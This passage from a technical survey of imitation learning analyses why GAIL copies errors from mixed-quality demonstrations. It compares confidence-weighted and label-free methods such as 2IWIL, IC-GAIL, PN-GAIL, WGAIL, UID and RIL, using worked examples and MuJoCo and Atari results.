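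GAIL falls short partly because it imitates even good data imperfectly. When trained only on good pairs, it reached 58% to 86% of the final checkpoint's return, depending on the task, and on HalfCheetah it fell below the average return of the evenly mixed data. But scaling the mixed data's average returns down by these percentages still gives roughly twice the return GAIL achieved on that data, so mixing the sources must have done further damage. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, since GAIL did almost as well with 3,000 good pairs as with 15,000 on every task except Swimmer.

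The forecast for Ant and Walker may be too high. It was calculated as if all runs were equally long, but on these tasks a run ends when the robot falls. Suppose the early walker falls after 250 steps while the final one lasts 1,000. Equal numbers of pairs then come from four poor runs for every good one, and the average return per run is about 1,570 instead of 3,097. Differences in run length can't explain the results on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where every run lasts the full 1,000 steps.

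A more general explanation is that the learner finds the poor behaviour first and gets stuck there. If the two checkpoints have no state-action pairs in common, a learner that copies only the early one reduces the divergence from 0.69 to 0.22 when the data is evenly mixed, and to 0.04 when 10% of it is good. In both cases, an ideal discriminator would still give a high reward for the final checkpoint's pairs, but the learner can't get it without first learning to run that way. Intermediate gaits appear in neither checkpoint's data, so they earn little reward. This would explain why GAIL's returns on Ant are close to the early checkpoint's and hardly depend on the share of good data. The returns alone can't confirm this, because they don't show which states the learner visited.

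HalfCheetah needs a further explanation, because GAIL scored below even the early checkpoint there. The policy network may be the cause. The experiment trained its policies with soft actor-critic, whose usual network outputs a bell curve over joint forces. If one source pushes a joint forward and the other pulls it back in the same position, the mixture has two peaks. A single bell curve can't reproduce both, and it may settle on a force in between that neither source would use.

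Unstable adversarial training could also contribute, but it can't be the only cause. Behavioural cloning has no discriminator, and on the evenly mixed data it scored even lower than GAIL on all four tasks (1,342 on Ant and 308 on Walker, for example).

The experiments support the claim that bad demonstrations produce a bad policy. They don't show that the policy's return matches the demonstrations' average, since in practice GAIL can do much worse. A low return also doesn't by itself show that the learner copied the demonstrator's errors.

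### Atari: a failure that is not copying

GAIL's low returns on Atari illustrate this last point. Brown and colleagues used GAIL as a baseline for T-REX, their method of learning from rankings. They found GAIL so sensitive to poor demonstrations that they gave it better data than the other methods: ten demonstrations from the policy that had produced the best recording. They also tuned its settings on expert demonstrations of two of the games. They ran GAIL on Atari again, with new demonstrations, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, which proposed D-REX, the successor to T-REX. Both papers report the best of three training runs.

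| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX paper) | GAIL (T-REX paper) | Average demonstration (D-REX paper) | GAIL (D-REX paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 356 | 1,524 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 32 | 0.3 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0.3 | 85.5 | 62 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | 3.7 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 0 | 770 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 524 | 554 |
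| Space Invaders | 600 | 370 | 539 | 365 |

A learner that faithfully copied the demonstrator's errors would score about the same as the demonstrator. In the T-REX experiments, GAIL instead scored zero on three games and lost at Pong by 21 points, the worst possible result, because it had failed to learn the games. Brown and colleagues note that Tucker and colleagues saw similar failures in 2018, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning, and conclude that adversarial methods scale poorly to Atari.

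In the D-REX results, however, GAIL achieved between 68% and 117% of the average demonstration's score on five of the seven games. This is roughly what the averaging argument predicts when all the data comes from a single mediocre policy. GAIL still failed completely on Breakout, so scaling remains a problem, but GAIL can sometimes learn from screen images.

### Hopper: a gain that is not insight

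The opposite anomaly appears on MuJoCo's one-legged hopper, where GAIL outperformed its best demonstration. A method that only matches occupancy measures shouldn't be able to do this. In the D-REX experiments, GAIL scored 2,700, against 1,029 for the average demonstration and 1,168 for the best. In the T-REX experiments, which measured distance travelled, GAIL beat the best demonstration at all three levels of demonstration quality: 8.1 against 3.7, 11.0 against 5.4, and 12.6 against 8.0.

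One possible cause is the sign of GAIL's reward. Since D is below 1, −log D is always positive, so the learner receives some reward at every step. A hopper's run ends when it falls, and it receives nothing after that. If the discriminator outputs ½ throughout and γ = 0.99, a run that ends after 100 steps has a discounted return of about 44, while one that never ends has a return of about 69. Even if later steps look unlike the demonstrations, their reward can only fall towards zero, so staying upright never lowers the return. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a bias built into the reward and addresses it by having the discriminator also score what follows the end of a run. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative and is zero when the learner matches the data, so at that point it gives no bonus for staying upright.

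The discriminator also can't easily detect the difference, because it scores state-action pairs one at a time. A hopper that repeats the demonstrator's hop for three times as long produces much the same mix of pairs. The averaging argument rules out this case by assuming that every run has the same total weight, which is true only if the comparison includes the time after a fall.

Results on the other robots partly fit this explanation. HalfCheetah runs can't end early, so GAIL can't gain from surviving longer. In both papers, it fell short of the best demonstration on this robot, with a return of 85 against 188 in the D-REX experiments. Ant runs can end early, and GAIL still fell short, travelling 5.8 against 54.6 at the better of two levels. But an ant can survive by standing still on four legs, which earns the bonus but covers no distance.

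Longer survival may explain GAIL's whole gain on Hopper, depending on how long the demonstrations lasted. The true reward on Hopper is one point per step for staying upright, plus an amount that depends on speed, minus a small penalty for effort. If the demonstrator hopped quickly but fell after 300 steps, a learner with the same gait could score 2,700 by lasting about 790 steps. If the demonstrations lasted the full 1,000 steps, nearly all of their 1,029 points came from staying upright, and the demonstrator barely moved. In that case, GAIL could not have gained from surviving longer, so it must have moved much faster than the demonstrator for some other reason.

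Brown and colleagues describe their MuJoCo data as one demonstration 1,000 steps long, which favours the second reading. But they report different average and best returns for Hopper, so there must have been more than one run, and a 1,000-step recording could contain several falls. The survival bonus is a plausible explanation, but these figures don't establish it.

GAIL may have outscored the best demonstration on Hopper without learning anything about the demonstrator's aim. Its reward favours long runs on every task, and long runs happen to score well on Hopper. On a task that should end as soon as possible, the same reward would encourage the learner to delay finishing.

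## Weighting demonstrations by labelled confidence

GAIL copies errors because every recorded state-action pair counts equally in the distribution it tries to match. If people scored each pair by how likely it is to have come from the optimal policy, the learner could give higher-scoring pairs more weight and match only the optimal part of the data. Wu and colleagues proposed two methods that do this and need scores for only a fraction of the pairs. They argue that scores are easier to get than good demonstrations, since basketball fans can judge plays they couldn't make themselves. They also argue that people can estimate the probability that a pair is optimal more easily than total reward, which some earlier work asked for, because many reward functions can share the same optimal policy.

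### The weighting identity

Write x for a state-action pair. Its *confidence score* is

r(x) = p(optimal | x)

This is the probability that an occurrence of x in the data came from the optimal policy. In the mixture model, where the optimal policy supplies a share α of the data, the chance that a randomly drawn pair is x and came from the optimal policy is α · p_opt(x). The same chance is also p(x) · r(x), the probability of drawing x times the probability that this x is optimal. Setting the two equal gives Bayes' rule:

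p_opt(x) = r(x) · p(x) / α

A learner can therefore compute any average over the optimal policy's pairs from the whole data set by giving each pair the *importance weight* r(x)/α. The weights average to one because the mean of r over the data is α. If α is one third, a pair with a score of 0.9 counts as 2.7 pairs and a pair with a score of 0.1 counts as 0.3.

In the one-state example, the optimal policy always picks Good and supplies a third of the data. Good makes up 60% of all the data, so its confidence score is 0.333 / 0.6, or 0.556. Error's score is 0 because the optimal policy never picks it. After weighting, Good's share of the data is 0.556 × 0.6 / 0.333, or 100%.

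An action's confidence score depends on how often the other policies do the same thing, not only on whether the action is right. The right action can therefore score as low as 0.556, and a perfect pass that poor players also make all the time gets a low score. Wu and colleagues write that a labeller needs only knowledge of optimal behaviour, but strictly, the labeller also needs to know what share of the demonstrations is optimal and what the other sources tend to do.

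The difference is harmless when every score is off by the same factor, because that factor also multiplies the mean score and cancels out. A labeller who graded Good 1 and Error 0 would therefore produce the same target here. With several states, a labeller's scores can be off by different factors in different states. In the earlier example of the corner that the optimal policy rarely visits and the poor policy visits often, the exact score for a Good pair is 0.31 in the corner. If the poor policy also picks Good 40% of the time elsewhere, the exact score there is 0.98. If a labeller scored both pairs 1, the learner would still learn the right actions, but the corner's share of the target would rise from 1% to 3%.

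The derivation does not require the "optimal" policy to be optimal. The weights recover whichever source the scores identify. With exact scores, the learner can therefore do better than the average demonstration, but its target is no better than the best source. If every owner of the cleaning robot detours around the same table, reweighting their recordings does not remove the detour.

### 2IWIL

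Weighting only the scored pairs would discard most of the data. Wu and colleagues' first method, *two-step importance weighting imitation learning* (2IWIL), trains a classifier on the scored pairs and uses it to score the rest.

The method begins by estimating α as the mean of the available scores. It then trains a classifier g, which should output a high number for optimal pairs and a low number for the others. The training uses the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero when z is large and positive. If the source of every pair were known, the classifier could minimise

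α · E_opt[ℓ(g(x))] + (1 − α) · E_non[ℓ(−g(x))]

The first term penalises low outputs on optimal pairs and the second penalises high outputs on non-optimal ones. Bayes' rule turns this into an average over scored pairs, in which a pair with a score of 0.7 counts as 70% of an optimal example and 30% of a non-optimal one. To bring in the unscored pairs, Wu and colleagues add β · ℓ(−g) and subtract it again, estimating the added copy from the unscored pairs and the subtracted copy from the scored ones:

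R(g) = E_scored[ r · (ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) + (1 − β) · ℓ(−g) ] + E_unscored[ β · ℓ(−g) ]

The scored and unscored pairs are random samples of the same data, so the expected value of the estimate is the same for every β between 0 and 1. The unscored pairs don't show which behaviour is good, but they can make the estimate less noisy. Wu and colleagues derive the β that minimises the noise, then use a simpler value that is correct if a covariance term is small. This value is the unscored share of the data, so β is 0.8 when a fifth of the pairs have scores.

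Next, the method converts the classifier's output into a score, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), for each unscored pair. This conversion is the reason for using the logistic loss, since some other common losses sort examples well but don't yield reliable probabilities. Finally, 2IWIL runs GAIL with the weights in place:

min over π, max over D:  E_{p_π}[log D(x)] + E_p[(r(x)/α) · log(1 − D(x))]

The policy's reward is still −log D. With exact confidence scores and an ideal discriminator, this is the reward GAIL would produce if all the demonstrations came from the optimal policy.

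The classifier is the weak point because it can overfit. For a scored pair with r above 1 − β, here 0.2, the total coefficient of ℓ(−g) is negative. A flexible network can then lower the estimated risk without limit by continually raising its outputs for such pairs, as long as it doesn't do the same for the unscored pairs. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues saw the estimate become negative, which led to overfitting, so they kept the responsible part of the formula from falling below zero.

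This removes the unlimited gain, but the classifier can still lower the corrected risk by memorising which pairs had scores. If it rated all of those near 1 and the others near 0, with α at one third and β at 0.8, the corrected risk would be close to zero, its lowest possible value. Wu and colleagues prove that the classifier's excess risk shrinks as the data grow. But their bound has separate terms for scored and unscored pairs, each falling with the square root of the number of pairs of that kind, so unscored data can't make up for having only a handful of scores.

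### IC-GAIL

Errors in 2IWIL's predicted scores carry over into the imitation step. Wu and colleagues' second method, *generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence* (IC-GAIL), avoids predicting scores. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and adds the non-optimal part of the data to the learner's own distribution:

p′(x) = α · p_π(x) + (1 − α) · p_non(x)

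The discriminator then compares p′ with the whole data set, p = α · p_opt + (1 − α) · p_non. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is zero only when p′ equals p. Both contain the same non-optimal term, so p_π must then equal p_opt. The learner does not need to make errors to match the data, because p′ already contains as many as the data do.

The learner can't sample from p_non directly, but Bayes' rule gives (1 − α) · p_non(x) = (1 − r(x)) · p(x). The scored pairs can therefore stand in for the non-optimal part, each with weight 1 − r:

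min over π, max over D:  E_p[log(1 − D(x))] + α · E_{p_π}[log D(x)] + E_scored[(1 − r(x)) · log D(x)]

This works in the one-state example. A learner that picks Good 60% of the time has reached GAIL's optimum, where both actions earn a reward of 0.69. IC-GAIL's ideal discriminator gives that learner 0.83 for Good and 0.56 for Error, so it continues to improve. When the learner always picks Good, p′ matches the data exactly and the two rewards are equal.

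The drawback is slow learning, because the learner's own behaviour makes up only a share α of p′. When α is small, p′ hardly changes whatever the learner does, and the rewards become nearly constant. For the learner at 60% Good, the reward for Good is 0.27 higher than for Error when α is one third, but only 0.08 higher when α is 0.1. Under 2IWIL, the difference is 0.98 in both cases. The errors of a real discriminator can easily hide a small difference.

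Wu and colleagues respond by setting a floor, τ, on the learner's share. They replace α in p′ with λ, the larger of τ and α, and shrink the non-optimal part to 1 − λ. In all their experiments τ is 0.7, while α is about one third. The two mixtures now balance at a different policy. Solving p = λ · p_π + (1 − λ) · p_non for the learner gives

p_π = (α/λ) · p_opt + (1 − α/λ) · p_non

With α at one third and λ at 0.7, this is 48% optimal and 52% non-optimal. In the one-state example, the learner would settle at 69% Good, much closer to GAIL's 60% than to 100%. Setting τ to 1 gives GAIL, as Wu and colleagues note.

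Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold biases the objective and report that IC-GAIL still reached near-optimal policies on four of five tasks. Optimizing this biased objective would produce that result only if the non-optimal policies were nearly as good as the optimal one. If those policies earned half the optimal return, a learner that optimized the objective perfectly would reach about 74% of the optimal return. Wu and colleagues list returns for the optimal policy and for random actions but not for the intermediate policies, so it's unclear whether the bias was small in these tasks or training ended at a better policy than the objective's optimum.

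### Experiments with a simulated labeller

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five MuJoCo tasks, using the same data as in their GAIL comparison: equal shares from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones, with scores for a random fifth of the pairs. The data sets were often tiny:

| Task | Scored pairs | Unscored pairs | Return of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 500 | 2,000 | 3,467 |
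| Walker | 400 | 1,600 | 3,694 |
| Ant | 120 | 480 | 4,143 |
| Swimmer | 5 | 20 | 349 |
| Hopper | 4 | 16 | 3,251 |

All the scores came from a probabilistic classifier rather than from people. The classifier was trained beforehand on the demonstration data to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the optimal policy. This is the quantity the theory requires, so the experiments test how well the methods work with roughly correct scores, but not whether people can supply such scores.

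Over five random seeds per task, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both beat plain GAIL by a large margin on most tasks, whether GAIL used all the pairs or only the scored ones. Weighted GAIL trained on the scored pairs never matched them, so the unscored pairs must also have helped. In a separate test, adding more unscored pairs raised the returns of both methods. 2IWIL learned faster, which matters when runs in the environment must be limited, but Wu and colleagues report that IC-GAIL had better final performance.

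The Hopper result is hard to interpret. A full Hopper run lasts 1,000 steps, but the learner had only 20 recorded pairs to learn a gait from, about seven of them from the optimal policy. GAIL's bonus for staying upright may explain part of the return, but it can't explain the advantage over the GAIL baselines, which received the same bonus.

Walker was the only task without a large gain. Wu and colleagues again blame a shortage of scores, because weighted GAIL reached only 0.2 on Walker but at least 0.4 on every other task. Yet Walker had 400 scores and Hopper had four, so tasks must differ greatly in how many scores they need.

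In *PN-GAIL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reran 2IWIL and IC-GAIL with demonstrations and scores from Wu and colleagues' published code. Neither method beat plain GAIL on Walker, where they suggest the scores were low on average. The optimal policy supplied a third of the pairs on every task, so exact scores would average about one third on each. If the Walker average was much lower, the simulated labeller's scores there were too low.

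### What wrong scores do

Suppose the labeller in the one-state example is too generous and gives Error a score of 0.2 instead of 0. The weighted amount of Good is still 0.333, but Error now contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The share of Good in the target is

0.333 / (0.333 + 0.08) ≈ 81%

so the learner makes an error about one time in five. That is half as often as under GAIL, but more data won't reduce it, because the target itself is wrong.

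Wu and colleagues tested sensitivity to wrong scores on Ant by adding Gaussian noise to each score, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. Both methods still performed well, and they concluded that the methods are robust enough to use with human labellers, who also make mistakes. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the noise was independent from pair to pair and zero on average, so a classifier fitted to many scores can average it out. If an Error pair gets 0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half, its average score is still 0 and the target is unchanged. The generous labeller's mistakes don't average out because they all go in the same direction.

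Real scores would have to lie between 0 and 1, so even random noise would do slight harm. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 and scores below 0 were raised to 0, Error's average score would be 0.08 and Good's share would fall to 91%. With a standard deviation of 0.4, Good's share would fall to 84%. Liu and colleagues tested their own method on a simulated pendulum with clipped noise at both levels, and report that performance remained satisfactory.

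People's scoring errors are likely to be systematic. In *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*, Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020) studied a related problem, training a classifier using only positive examples with confidence scores. They warn that annotation bias can skew the scores and make the classifier worse. Their correction requires knowing the rate at which positive examples are misclassified. They applied it to predicting drivers' drowsiness, with confidence based on manual annotation. Finding the corresponding error rate for a new imitation task would require checking some of the labels independently.

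The worst case for imitation is a labeller who shares the demonstrator's mistake. An owner who wrongly thinks the robot should go the long way round the table will give the detour a high score, and 2IWIL will then give it more weight in training. Scores add information about the goal that the recordings alone can't supply, but they are only as reliable as the labeller's understanding of that goal.

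Later comparisons have not used human scores either. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) reimplements 2IWIL and IC-GAIL as baselines and, having no confidence scores, uses the demonstrator's normalised reward instead. Liu and colleagues do the same in some of their experiments. This gives the learner information from the true reward, which an imitation learner isn't supposed to have. It also changes what the score means. Demonstrations from a policy that earns half the optimal reward get a score of about 0.5, even in states that only this policy visits, where the exact score is 0.

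### The objection about frequent pairs

Liu and colleagues argue that 2IWIL has a more basic flaw in that it rewards state-action pairs for being frequent in the imperfect data. They imagine a state with two actions, where the first has a confidence score of 0.8 and the second has a score of 0.2 but occurs five times as often. Multiplying score by relative frequency gives 0.8 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so 2IWIL treats the second as more typical of optimal behaviour. Liu and colleagues consider the first action clearly better and conclude that 2IWIL can learn a poor policy.

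If the scores are exact, however, 2IWIL is right to favour the second action. Suppose the data contain 10 examples of the first action, each scored 0.8, and 50 of the second, each scored 0.2. Then 8 examples of the first action and 10 of the second came from the optimal policy, so it took the second action 10 times out of 18. The first action has a higher score because the poor policies took it only 2 times out of 42. An optimal policy takes both actions only if they are equally good, so the difference in scores doesn't mean that one is better.

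At the ideal optimum with exact scores, then, the objection fails. Multiplying by frequency is what Bayes' rule requires, and the result is p_opt.

But the example describes a real problem when the scores are grades. If 0.2 means "this is a poor action", the learner will still take the poor action 56% of the time because it is so common. Human labellers could easily read the question this way, and Liu and colleagues evidently do when they call the first action better.

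The problem also arises when the scores are estimates. A small mistake in the score of a frequent pair has a large effect, because the pair's frequency multiplies it. Suppose the optimal policy in the one-state example supplies only 10% of the data. Good then makes up 46% of the pairs and Error 54%, and the exact score for Good is 0.22. If Error gets a score of 0.2 instead of 0, the learner's share of Good falls to 48%. With the same mistake, the share was 81% when the optimal policy supplied a third of the data.

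Finally, how often the learner takes an action can distort 2IWIL's reward during training. With an ideal discriminator, the reward is infinite for any state-action pair that has a score above zero and that the learner hasn't yet tried, even if the score is low. The reward falls as the learner takes the action more often, and the distortion is gone at the optimum, but a real learner may never get there.

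### PN-GAIL's positive and negative risks

Liu and colleagues' method, Positive-Negative GAIL (PN-GAIL), also trains the discriminator on the non-optimal part of the demonstrations. The discriminator's loss on the demonstrations has two terms, a *positive risk* and a *negative risk*:

α · E_opt[−log(1 − D(x))] + (1 − α) · E_non[−log D(x)]

The positive risk penalises the discriminator for attributing optimal demonstrations to the learner. The negative risk penalises it for failing to put non-optimal demonstrations in the learner's class, where rewards are low. Rewriting both terms with the confidence scores, and adding the learner's own pairs, gives the full objective:

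min over π, max over D:  E_{p_π}[log D(x)] + E_p[r(x) · log(1 − D(x))] + E_p[(1 − r(x)) · log D(x)]

The first two terms resemble 2IWIL's, apart from the missing division by α. The third is new. For a fixed learner, the ideal discriminator is

D(x) = ((1 − r(x)) · p(x) + p_π(x)) / (p(x) + p_π(x))

so the reward −log D(x) can never exceed −log(1 − r(x)). That is 0.22 for a pair with a score of 0.2 and 1.61 for a pair with a score of 0.8, however frequent the pairs are. PN-GAIL therefore removes 2IWIL's unlimited reward for frequent pairs with low scores.

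Liu and colleagues also show that, with this discriminator, the learner minimises a quantity that pulls it towards the whole data set and pushes it away from the non-optimal part. They infer that it imitates only the optimal demonstrations. The pull and the push don't always balance at p_opt, however. In a task with a single state, a learner at its optimum must earn the same reward for every action it takes, and solving for that condition gives

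p_π(x) = p(x) · max(0, c · r(x) − 1)

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. PN-GAIL drops every action whose score is below 1/c and, among the rest, shifts weight towards high scores. Frequency still matters. In Liu and colleagues' example with exact scores, c is about 6.7, and the learner takes the first action 72% of the time, although the optimal policy takes it 44% of the time. This costs nothing when both actions are equally good. In longer tasks the learner could favour states that poor policies seldom reach, and Liu and colleagues don't prove that its return would remain optimal.

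The cutoff is useful when scores are wrong. The following table gives the share of Good at each objective's ideal optimum in the one-state example.

| Method | Exact scores, 1/3 optimal data | Error scored 0.2, 1/3 optimal data | Error scored 0.2, 10% optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 60% | 60% | 46% |
| 2IWIL | 100% | 81% | 48% |
| IC-GAIL without threshold | 100% | 81% | 48% |
| IC-GAIL with τ = 0.7 | 69% | 66% | 46% |
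| PN-GAIL | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With a third of the data optimal, PN-GAIL's cutoff is 0.208, just enough to exclude an Error scored 0.2. If the labeller scored Error at 0.3, PN-GAIL would settle at 87% Good and 2IWIL at 74%. With only 10% optimal data, Good and Error have almost the same score, and neither method can separate them. PN-GAIL can work despite moderate mistakes in the scores, but only if good pairs still score clearly higher than bad ones.

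### A different classifier

Liu and colleagues also changed the classifier. They point out that 2IWIL's formula pushes the classifier's output up on scored pairs and down on unscored pairs, the problem described above. Their version adds a matching term that pulls the output on unscored pairs towards one half instead of zero. It also limits the combined correction from the unscored pairs to a narrow range, ±0.01 on most tasks.

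The average error of the predicted scores fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on Ant and from 0.13 to 0.01 on Walker. It fell less on Swimmer, from 0.36 to 0.29, where five pairs had scores. The earlier error of 0.21 on Ant is about as large as the generous labeller's mistake in the one-state example, so the old classifier may have been doing serious damage.

The narrow range may explain much of the improvement, because whenever the correction reaches its limit, it no longer influences training and the classifier learns from the scored pairs alone. If so, the unscored pairs harmed 2IWIL's classifier, which they were meant to help. They would still be useful in the imitation step once they had accurate scores.

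### PN-GAIL's results

Liu and colleagues tested PN-GAIL on the five MuJoCo tasks and on Pendulum, in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. As before, they used five seeds, and a fifth of the pairs had scores. PN-GAIL earned the highest return on all six tasks. Versions with only the new objective or only the new classifier did clearly worse on some tasks, so both changes contributed.

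Liu and colleagues designed the Pendulum experiment to show the frequency problem, with four times as many pairs from a half-trained policy as from the optimal one. They report that PN-GAIL learned a near-optimal policy while 2IWIL and the other baselines failed. In their results table, PN-GAIL's final return was −466, compared with −117 for the optimal policy and −1,201 for random actions. This is about two thirds of the way from random to optimal, which is a clear gain but short of near-optimal.

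This experiment can't show that 2IWIL fails with exact scores, because Liu and colleagues used normalised rewards as the scores. If pairs from the optimal policy averaged 0.9 and pairs from the half-trained policy averaged 0.5, with four half-trained pairs for every optimal one, the half-trained policy would supply 2.0 of a total weight of 2.9, or 69% of 2IWIL's target. By Bayes' rule, such scores should give a poor result even for a learner with unlimited data. A test on Ant with ten poor pairs for every optimal one has the same limitation, because its scores were also normalised rewards. In that test, PN-GAIL reached 2,960, compared with 4,272 for the optimal policy, while the other weighting methods ended close to GAIL.

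The other MuJoCo results are better evidence about 2IWIL, because their scores came from Wu and colleagues' simulated labeller and were meant to be probabilities. 2IWIL has the right optimum, so if the labeller's scores were accurate, PN-GAIL's advantage there must have come from small samples, errors in the predicted scores or the course of training. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes the negative risk as a way to counteract a bias towards frequent pairs. This is a fair description of its practical effect if "bias" means one that arises from imperfect scores and limited data.

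Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of scored pairs to 1% of the data on Ant (six of 600) and 3% on Hopper (three of 100), and they report only a marginal decline. A classifier can't learn much from six scores about a robot whose state has 111 dimensions unless the good and bad policies are very easy to tell apart. If they are that different, a method might be able to separate them without any scores.

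## Estimating the weights without confidence labels

2IWIL estimates its weights from confidence scores that people give to a fraction of the recorded pairs. Several later methods do without these scores, but each needs a substitute, because unlabelled behaviour alone does not show which parts are errors. Some rely on an assumption about the data, for example that most of it is good. Others use information that is easier to collect than scores, such as a ranking of a few recordings or a note of who made each one.

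### The discriminator's own output

GAIL already trains a classifier, the discriminator, on the demonstrations. In *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) derive weights from the discriminator's output. Their method, WGAIL, multiplies each recorded pair's term in the discriminator's objective by a weight w, as 2IWIL does.

To choose w, they look for the policy that improves most on the one that generated the data while staying close to it. The solution multiplies the original probability of each action by e^(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and β controls how far the policy moves. They prove that this policy is at least as good as the original in every state, so e^(A/β) is a good weight if the advantages are known.

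An imitation learner doesn't know them. WGAIL borrows an estimate from AIRL: the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes the action. Combining this estimate with the formula for the ideal discriminator gives

w(s, a) = [(1/D(s, a) − 1) · π(a | s)]^(1/(β + 1))

where π is the learner's current policy. Everything on the right is available during training.

At the ideal optimum, however, the weight measures only how common an action is, because solving the same equations for w gives the demonstrator's action probability raised to the power 1/β. In the one-state example with 60% Good, setting β to 1 raises Good's share of the target to 69%. If the optimal policy supplies only 10% of the data, Good's share falls from 46% to 42%. Wang and colleagues describe the new target as a less random version of the original policy.

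These methods treat common behaviour as good, because optimal demonstrations resemble each other while mistakes differ. This can work even when most of the data is errors. If the 54% that are errors were split equally among three kinds, each kind would make up 18% of the data, and weighting by frequency would raise Good from 46% to 69%. But habitual mistakes would also get a high weight, such as the detour of an owner who nearly always takes the long way round the table.

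A real discriminator is not ideal either. WGAIL starts with equal weights and stops updating them early in training, while the learner still performs poorly and the discriminator can easily distinguish it from the demonstrator.

Wang and colleagues tested WGAIL on four MuJoCo tasks and measured how far the robot travelled. When half the data came from an optimal policy and half from an early checkpoint, WGAIL travelled 182 on Ant, compared with 114 for GAIL and 178 for the optimal policy. On HalfCheetah it travelled 190, compared with 85 for GAIL. With data from three checkpoints, the average weights on Ant were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587, which matched the checkpoints' order of quality. The gains were less consistent without optimal data. On Walker, with a mixture of data from two half-trained checkpoints, WGAIL travelled 5.3 and GAIL 6.7. On Atari, Wang and colleagues report only minor improvements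 over GAIL.

WGAIL failed on Ant when the optimal policy supplied 12.5% or none of the data. Wang and colleagues had expected trouble in this range, since statisticians usually consider robust estimation hopeless when more than 50% of the data is contaminated. WGAIL still beat GAIL when the optimal policy supplied 25% or 50% of the data, which they attribute to useful information in the non-optimal data.

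### The learner's current behaviour

An untrained learner behaves badly, so demonstrations that resemble its behaviour are probably bad too. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) uses this idea in a method called UID. UID adapts *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. The learner's own state-action pairs are the known class, and the demonstrations are the mixture.

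UID assumes that a share m of the demonstrations matches the learner's current behaviour, and calls the rest the residual:

p(x) = m · p_π(x) + (1 − m) · p_res(x)

The discriminator compares the learner with the residual instead of with the whole data set. UID can't sample from the residual, so it averages over all the demonstrations and subtracts m times the same average over the learner's pairs. As in 2IWIL, UID limits this difference so that it can't take a sign the true quantity could never have.

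Suppose m is one half and the learner in the one-state example picks Good 20% of the time and Error 80%. Half of its behaviour is 10 points of Good and 40 points of Error. Subtracting these from the data's 60 points of Good and 40 points of Error leaves 50 points of Good and no Error, so the learner's first target is entirely Good.

The target moves as the learner improves. When the learner reaches 60% Good, the residual is also 60% Good, and nothing pushes the learner further. Wang, Du and Xu prove in general that the objective is at its minimum only when the learner matches the whole mixture. UID therefore has the same ideal end point as GAIL. It would push a learner at 80% Good back towards errors more strongly than GAIL would, with a reward gap of 0.98 in favour of Error compared with GAIL's 0.54.

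Any lasting advantage must therefore come from how training proceeds or from stopping it before it finishes. Wang, Du and Xu describe the process as self-paced learning, in which the learner copies the best demonstrations first and gradually covers the others. Their measurements fit this account. UID's discriminator recognised non-optimal demonstrations much better than GAIL's did, but its accuracy on the optimal ones declined during training.

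UID scored higher than GAIL on three MuJoCo tasks with two kinds of imperfect data, although the difference was not significant at the 5% level in two of the six comparisons. Wang, Du and Xu also reduced the share of optimal demonstrations on Ant from 50% to 17%. WGAIL did best at 50% but dropped to about GAIL's level below 25%, while UID stayed above GAIL throughout.

The UID experiments also used human demonstrations, which are rare in this literature. In ten recordings, people steered a simulated robot arm to try to fit a nut onto a peg, and only three of the recordings counted as optimal by total reward. UID did best of the five methods tested. This is only one task, but the result shows that UID's advantage isn't limited to data from half-trained policies.

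The assumption fails when bad demonstrations don't resemble a beginner's behaviour. An untrained cleaning robot bumps about in the hallway but doesn't take the owner's smooth detour round one particular table, so subtracting the robot's behaviour leaves that detour in the target.

### A majority of good data

If most of the data is optimal, a classifier can tolerate the rest as mislabelled examples. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) presents RIL, a method that assumes most of the data is optimal. In the mixture model, this means α is above one half, but RIL does not require its value.

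RIL depends on a *symmetric loss*, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant c for every z. The function 1/(1 + e^z) has this property, but the logistic loss does not. A wrong label replaces ℓ(z) with ℓ(−z), which equals c − ℓ(z). Wrong labels therefore cancel some of the correct ones, but they don't change the best classifier as long as they are in the minority.

RIL's classifier compares the demonstrations with a second mixture, made up of a share λ of non-optimal data and a share 1 − λ of the learner's own behaviour. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that the learner itself behaves like a blend of the optimal and non-optimal policies, with an optimal share κ that rises during training. They prove that the classifier's average loss is then

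(α − κ(1 − λ)) · (loss for separating optimal from non-optimal pairs) + a constant

As long as the factor in front is positive, the classifier that best separates the two contaminated mixtures also best separates good pairs from bad. A learner that makes this classifier's task as hard as possible becomes the optimal policy. If α is above one half, setting λ to one half keeps the factor positive for every possible learner. When α is 0.6, the factor falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as the learner improves, so the signal weakens but never reverses.

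RIL takes the non-optimal data for the second mixture from the demonstrations that its classifier currently labels as bad, a technique called pseudo-labelling. A classifier that learns from its own labels can grow more confident in its mistakes, so Tangkaratt and colleagues combine pseudo-labelling with co-training, in which two classifiers supply labels for each other. They report that RIL was more robust to noisy demonstrations than earlier methods on continuous-control tasks.

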